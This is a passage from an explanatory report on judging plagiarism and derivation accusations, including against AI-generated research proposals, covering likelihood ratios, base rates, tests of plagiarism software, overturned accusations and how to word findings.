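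A match is therefore stronger evidence if someone named the source before the texts were compared. If an engineer says at the outset that a proposal uses her paper, the investigator makes one comparison, with a 0.1% risk of a false match. But if a program picked her paper out of 100,000, the investigator has to account for all 100,000 comparisons.

The same problem arises when many people make one comparison each. Suppose 1,000 engineers each check a new AI proposal against their own papers, and none of those papers was its source. If the false-match rate is 0.1%, one engineer on average will find a match. That engineer will complain and the others will have nothing to report, so the public will hear only about the match.

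An investigator can limit this risk by using one kind of evidence to search and another to confirm. If the search found a paper through its rare words, those words cannot count again as confirmation. The investigator could instead check the 100 chance matches for an odd detail in the proposal, such as readings every 17 minutes. If 1 in 200 independent papers has that detail, an average of 0.5 of the 100 chance matches will have it, so a match on that detail alone is not conclusive. Checking for a second odd detail, found in 1 in 1,000 independent papers, would almost certainly eliminate any chance matches that remain.

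### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists keep the strength of the evidence apart from the base rate. They express that strength as a likelihood ratio, which updates the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 2% corresponds to prior odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The conference's detector is 51.3/5, or about 10.3, times as likely to flag a derivative proposal as one that is not derivative. Multiplying the prior odds by 10.3 gives posterior odds of 10.3/49, or 0.21. This is a probability of 0.21/1.21, or 17%, the same figure that counting proposals gave.

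Now suppose the investigator finds that the flagged proposal and the engineer's paper both use the 17-minute interval, a match with a likelihood ratio of 200. The odds rise to 0.21 × 200, or 42 to 1, and the probability to 98%.

This result depends on the interval being rare in independent work. If the interval is a manufacturer's default that a quarter of independent engineers keep, the ratio is 4 instead of 200, and the probability is about 46%.

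A ratio of 200 has to be multiplied by the prior odds to give the odds of derivation. Treating the ratio itself as odds of 200 to 1 is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the chance of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the chance that the accused is innocent given the evidence. Forensic scientists usually report only the ratio and leave the prior odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the evidence.

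The formula also works when the detector flags nothing. The detector passes 48.7% of derivative proposals and 95% of others, a ratio of 0.51, so a clean result only roughly halves the odds that a proposal is derivative. At a base rate of 24%, about one in seven proposals that pass the check would still be derivative.

#### Signals that depend on each other

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signals are independent, and two detectors often are not. Suppose programs A and B each flag 80% of derivative outputs and 10% of others. A flag from either program has a likelihood ratio of 8, so flags from both appear to have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 = 64.

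If both programs react to shared technical vocabulary, however, they will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that once A has flagged an output, B also flags it in 90% of derivative cases and 60% of innocent ones. The probability of two flags is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for derivative outputs and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for innocent ones, so the correct ratio is 12. At a base rate of 2%, this ratio gives a 20% probability that an output flagged by both programs is derivative. Treating the two flags as independent would wrongly give 57%.

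Many pieces of evidence in a derivation case are not independent of each other. BM25 scores and embedding scores both rise when two papers share a subject. Shared formulas and shared citations may both come from one textbook. Two experts' judgments are not independent if one expert has read the other's accusation.

The investigator should therefore ask how often innocent papers that already share the earlier features also share the new one. Without data on this, it is safer to count only the strongest signal in each group. A log showing that the model opened the suspected paper usually adds more than another measure of textual similarity, because it is a different kind of record.

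### What tests of plagiarism software found

Higgins, Lin and Evans (2016), in *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, measured the errors of iThenticate, a program that many journals use, on 399 manuscripts submitted to a genetics journal. The program reports the percentage of a manuscript that matches earlier texts. One of the researchers read the matching passages and counted a manuscript as plagiarised if it had at least one sentence with 80% of its words copied. By this standard, 66 manuscripts (17%) contained plagiarism.

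| Cutoff score | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Other manuscripts flagged (of 333) | Share of flags that are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 66 | 222 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 56 | 65 | 46% | 4.3 |
| 25% | 31 | 11 | 74% | 14 |
| 39% | 8 | 0 | 100% | Not calculable without a false positive |

The researchers recommended a cutoff of 15%, which gave the highest sum of recall and the share of innocent manuscripts cleared. Of the 121 manuscripts that scored above it, 65 were innocent. At a journal where only 2% of manuscripts contain plagiarism, 92% of the manuscripts flagged at the same cutoff would be innocent.

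*Ambiguity in Ethical Standards* notes that a strict cutoff of 50% overlap helps remove false positives but catches only the most obvious cases. At the genetics journal, it would have caught one manuscript in 66.

Reading the passages is a better remedy. It took about six minutes for a plagiarised manuscript and one minute for any other, so a reader could have checked all 121 flags in less than seven hours.

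The study probably overstates the program's recall, because the researcher checked only the passages that the program had highlighted, so any plagiarism it missed was not counted. The standard for plagiarism also covered only copied wording, so a manuscript that took a method from another paper and reworded it would have counted as innocent. In 35 of the 66 cases, authors had reused their own earlier text, which many people regard as a lesser offence.

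*Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) compared 15 programs on documents in eight languages. The researchers had plagiarised the documents deliberately, and graded each program from 0 to 5 on how much of the copying it found. Several of them help organise conferences that some of the vendors sponsor, but the vendors did not pay for the test.

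No program reached the 3.75 points the researchers required for the label "useful". The table gives the best average score any program achieved for each kind of disguise.

| How the researchers disguised the source | Best score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Copied without changes | 3.2 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 2.7 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 1.7 |
| Translated | 1.1 |

Low scores for direct copying are partly due to sources missing from the programs' databases. On Wikipedia articles, which every program should be able to find, the best score was 5.0 for copied text but 2.8 for paraphrases.

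False positives spoiled the reports of four of the 15 programs. Some programs counted correctly quoted passages as matches because they did not recognise German or French quotation marks or indented quotations. Others matched common phrases. The test included too few original documents to estimate a false-positive rate.

Foltýnek and colleagues want vendors to drop the single similarity percentage because institutions misuse it to decide cases. They also advise having an experienced person read every report. Newer programs that compare meaning instead of words still need this check. In PAN's 2025 test, more than half of the matches reported by the program with the highest recall were wrong.

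### Accusations that did not hold up

Accusers seldom withdraw an accusation. Foster was unusual in giving up his attribution of the *Funeral Elegy* to Shakespeare. Gupta and Pruthi lowered their experts' scores when source authors disagreed, but they did so before publishing. More often, a university rejects an accusation and the accuser continues to defend it.

In 2013 Uwe Kamenz, a professor in Dortmund, scanned the 1991 law thesis of Frank-Walter Steinmeier, later Germany's president, with his own software and accused him of plagiarism. According to DW's *Steinmeier cleared of plagiarism* (2013), a committee at the University of Giessen found "technical weaknesses" in the citations but no academic misconduct, and Steinmeier kept his doctorate.

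Kamenz had already answered his critics in *Stellungnahme zur Kritik an dem ProfNet Prüfbericht 8048 (Steinmeier)* (2013), which shows how the software went wrong. The program looked for any seven consecutive words that also appeared in texts found online or in its own collection, which included 15,000 dissertations. It reported 413 "indications of plagiarism". Searching so many texts for such short matches will produce coincidences, and one was the stock phrase "to put it in the words of Ernst Bloch".

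Other errors arose when two works quoted the same source. Steinmeier had quoted a 1979 edition of a book by Ernst Fraenkel, but the program attributed the passage to a 1973 work by another author who had quoted the same text. Faulty scans gave some sources the wrong page numbers, and the program sometimes missed quotation marks and footnotes. One critic, the political scientist Stephan Leibfried, counted at least 50 legal texts among 163 suspicious passages in the main text and thought that only eight passages could, with some effort, pass for plagiarism. Kamenz objected that Leibfried had not listed them.

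Kamenz argued that the program only pointed out similarities and that its results were not accusations of copying. But in the same document he treated the matches as offences, writing that Steinmeier had "forgotten" quotation marks more than 400 times and taking this as proof of intent. By then he had conceded that the Bloch phrase was not plagiarism, and the program had rated some of its matches as 0% likely to be plagiarism.

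A real match also doesn't prove that the accused person did the copying. In September 2024 a reporter revealed that a 2002 paper co-written by Darryll Pines, now president of the University of Maryland, contained about 1,500 uncredited words from a 1996 website. An outside law firm investigated, with three rounds of external review, according to Plagiarism Today's *UMD President Darryll Pines Cleared of Plagiarism* (2025). The Baltimore Banner reports that the committee confirmed a problem with the text of two papers but found no evidence of misconduct by Pines. A text comparison cannot show which of several authors copied a passage, or whether a borrowed idea in an AI-assisted paper came from the model or its user.

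Accused authors are sometimes penalized before their case is decided. Two researchers at the University of Malta complained that a 2021 article that Andrew Azzopardi, a dean there, wrote with a student repeated text from their work. The article cited them but did not put the text in quotation marks. According to Plagiarism Today's *University Dean Cleared in Plagiarism Probe*, the complaint led to the article's retraction, and the university cleared Azzopardi only after that.

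A university's verdict may not settle a dispute either. The State News (2025) notes that observers often criticise universities' reviews of their own people, and that the details of one at Michigan State University are largely unclear. Writing to the source's authors, as Gupta and Pruthi did, could make a verdict more credible, since an author can confirm a real case or point out that a match is superficial.

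### Whether an AI wrote the text

Accusing someone of secretly using AI is different from accusing them of copying a source, and it involves different detectors and different errors. *How a university's AI witch hunt derailed a student's career* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a student at Australian Catholic University whom the university wrongly accused of using AI. The six-month investigation left her transcript marked "results withheld", and she lost a graduate nursing position as a result. The dispute was about who had written the words, so nobody needed to find a source.

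Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports a similar dispute, in which Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Critics had alleged that her book contained invented references and other signs of AI use. Invented references can suggest that a model wrote a passage, but they do not identify the work the passage's ideas came from.

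A text's ideas can be copied or new whether a person or a model wrote it. If both sides agree that a model wrote the output, an AI detector adds no evidence of copying. If they disagree, its result can at most change which base rate of copying applies, for example if AI-written proposals in that field are known to be derivative more often than human ones.

### Who bears the error

Students have the least protection against a false accusation. Keith Altman, a lawyer who specialises in education, told The Diamondback (2025) that the average accused student gets neither an independent third party nor an investigation as thorough as the one Pines received. Yet a large university that checks every essay can produce many false positives. If it screens 20,000 essays at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 2% of them are plagiarised, it will wrongly flag about 196 essays.

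Researchers who used a model in good faith face another risk. The output may well derive from a paper they have never heard of, which would make an accusation against them partly right. In May 2026 Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, published the commentary that proposes adding such cases to the definition of misconduct. According to Northwestern University, they hold users responsible for avoiding plagiarism by doing their own background research and reviewing the output carefully.

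Holding users responsible for copying in a model's output gives them a reason to check it, and otherwise anyone could blame the software. But a careful check can fail. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, the models' searches probably missed between a quarter and two fifths of the copied papers. Sanctions can include retraction, loss of funding, dismissal and loss of a degree. The US Public Health Service rules already require proof that a person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Someone who published a model's proposal without any search may have been reckless, but someone who searched thoroughly and missed a reworded source was not. The original author should get credit in both cases, and a journal can correct the citation without deciding whether anyone is guilty.

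A developer can face thousands of possible accusers, since every author can compare a published output with their own work, and some will find a match by chance. The developer has the records that could refute an accusation, so it can defend itself better than an accused student can. But outsiders have little reason to trust a denial if the developer keeps those records secret.

Missing a real case harms the author of the source, who may never learn of it. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* reports that two researchers in India emailed the AI researcher Byeongjun Park to say that a manuscript by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. Without that email he might not have known.

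Such losses are unlikely to fall evenly. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) argue that misattribution does the most harm to underrepresented authors. Experts are also more likely to recognise a famous paper than an obscure one. Software has similar gaps. In the 2020 test, the best program scored 4.0 on English documents and 2.2 on Czech ones, and no program found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal.

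#### How sure to be before accusing

Both errors have a cost, so the right threshold depends on what happens after the accusation. An investigator should act if the expected harm of staying silent exceeds the expected harm of acting, which is the case when

odds of derivation > harm of a false accusation / harm of a missed case

If publicly accusing an innocent person does ten times as much harm as missing a case, an accusation is justified only when the odds of guilt exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If sending a needless private question does a fifth as much harm as missing a case, a probability of about 17% is enough to justify asking. At a base rate of 2%, a positive result from the detector would just about justify the question, but not the accusation.

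Official standards of proof can be lower than that. The US Public Health Service rules require a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means the allegation is more likely true than not. A committee that relied on flags that are right 76% of the time would meet this standard in each case, yet about one in four of the people it punished would be innocent.

### How to word a finding

A report should use no stronger words than its evidence supports and should specify the wrong it describes. *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* distinguishes between copyright infringement, plagiarism and poor scholarship, such as not knowing the relevant literature. The claim that an output derives from a particular paper is about origin and doesn't establish any of these three wrongs.

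The table lists suggested wording for the invented proposal about leaking pipes. Each row applies only when the evidence in the rows above it is also available, because neither access nor influence alone proves derivation.

| Evidence | What the report may say | What it may not say yet |
|---|---|---|
| A match | "The proposal resembles the engineer's paper. The search covered 100,000 papers and would return about 100 matches by chance." | That the proposal uses the paper's method |
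| A full feature comparison | "The paper disclosed all four steps of the method two years earlier. Two of the steps are standard practice. The proposal should cite the paper." | That the model took the method from the paper |
| Proof of access | "The log shows that the model opened the paper before it wrote the proposal. Both texts use an unusual 17-minute interval. Derivation is much more probable than coincidence." | That the model would not have proposed the method without the paper |
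| An influence test | "With the paper available, 60 of 100 answers contained the method. Without it, 12 did. The proposal probably derives from the paper." | That the user knew of the paper, or that anyone committed misconduct |

Even the last row shows only that the disputed proposal probably got its method from the paper. In that example, at least 48 of the 60 answers contain the method because of the paper, but up to 12 might have contained it anyway, and the test cannot show which group the proposal belongs to.

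The investigator should support the report's wording with the number of documents searched, the detector's false-positive rate on similar texts, and the assumed base rate. If the search finds nothing, the investigator should write "The search found no source among these 100,000 papers" rather than call the proposal original, and should give the search's recall on reworded texts.
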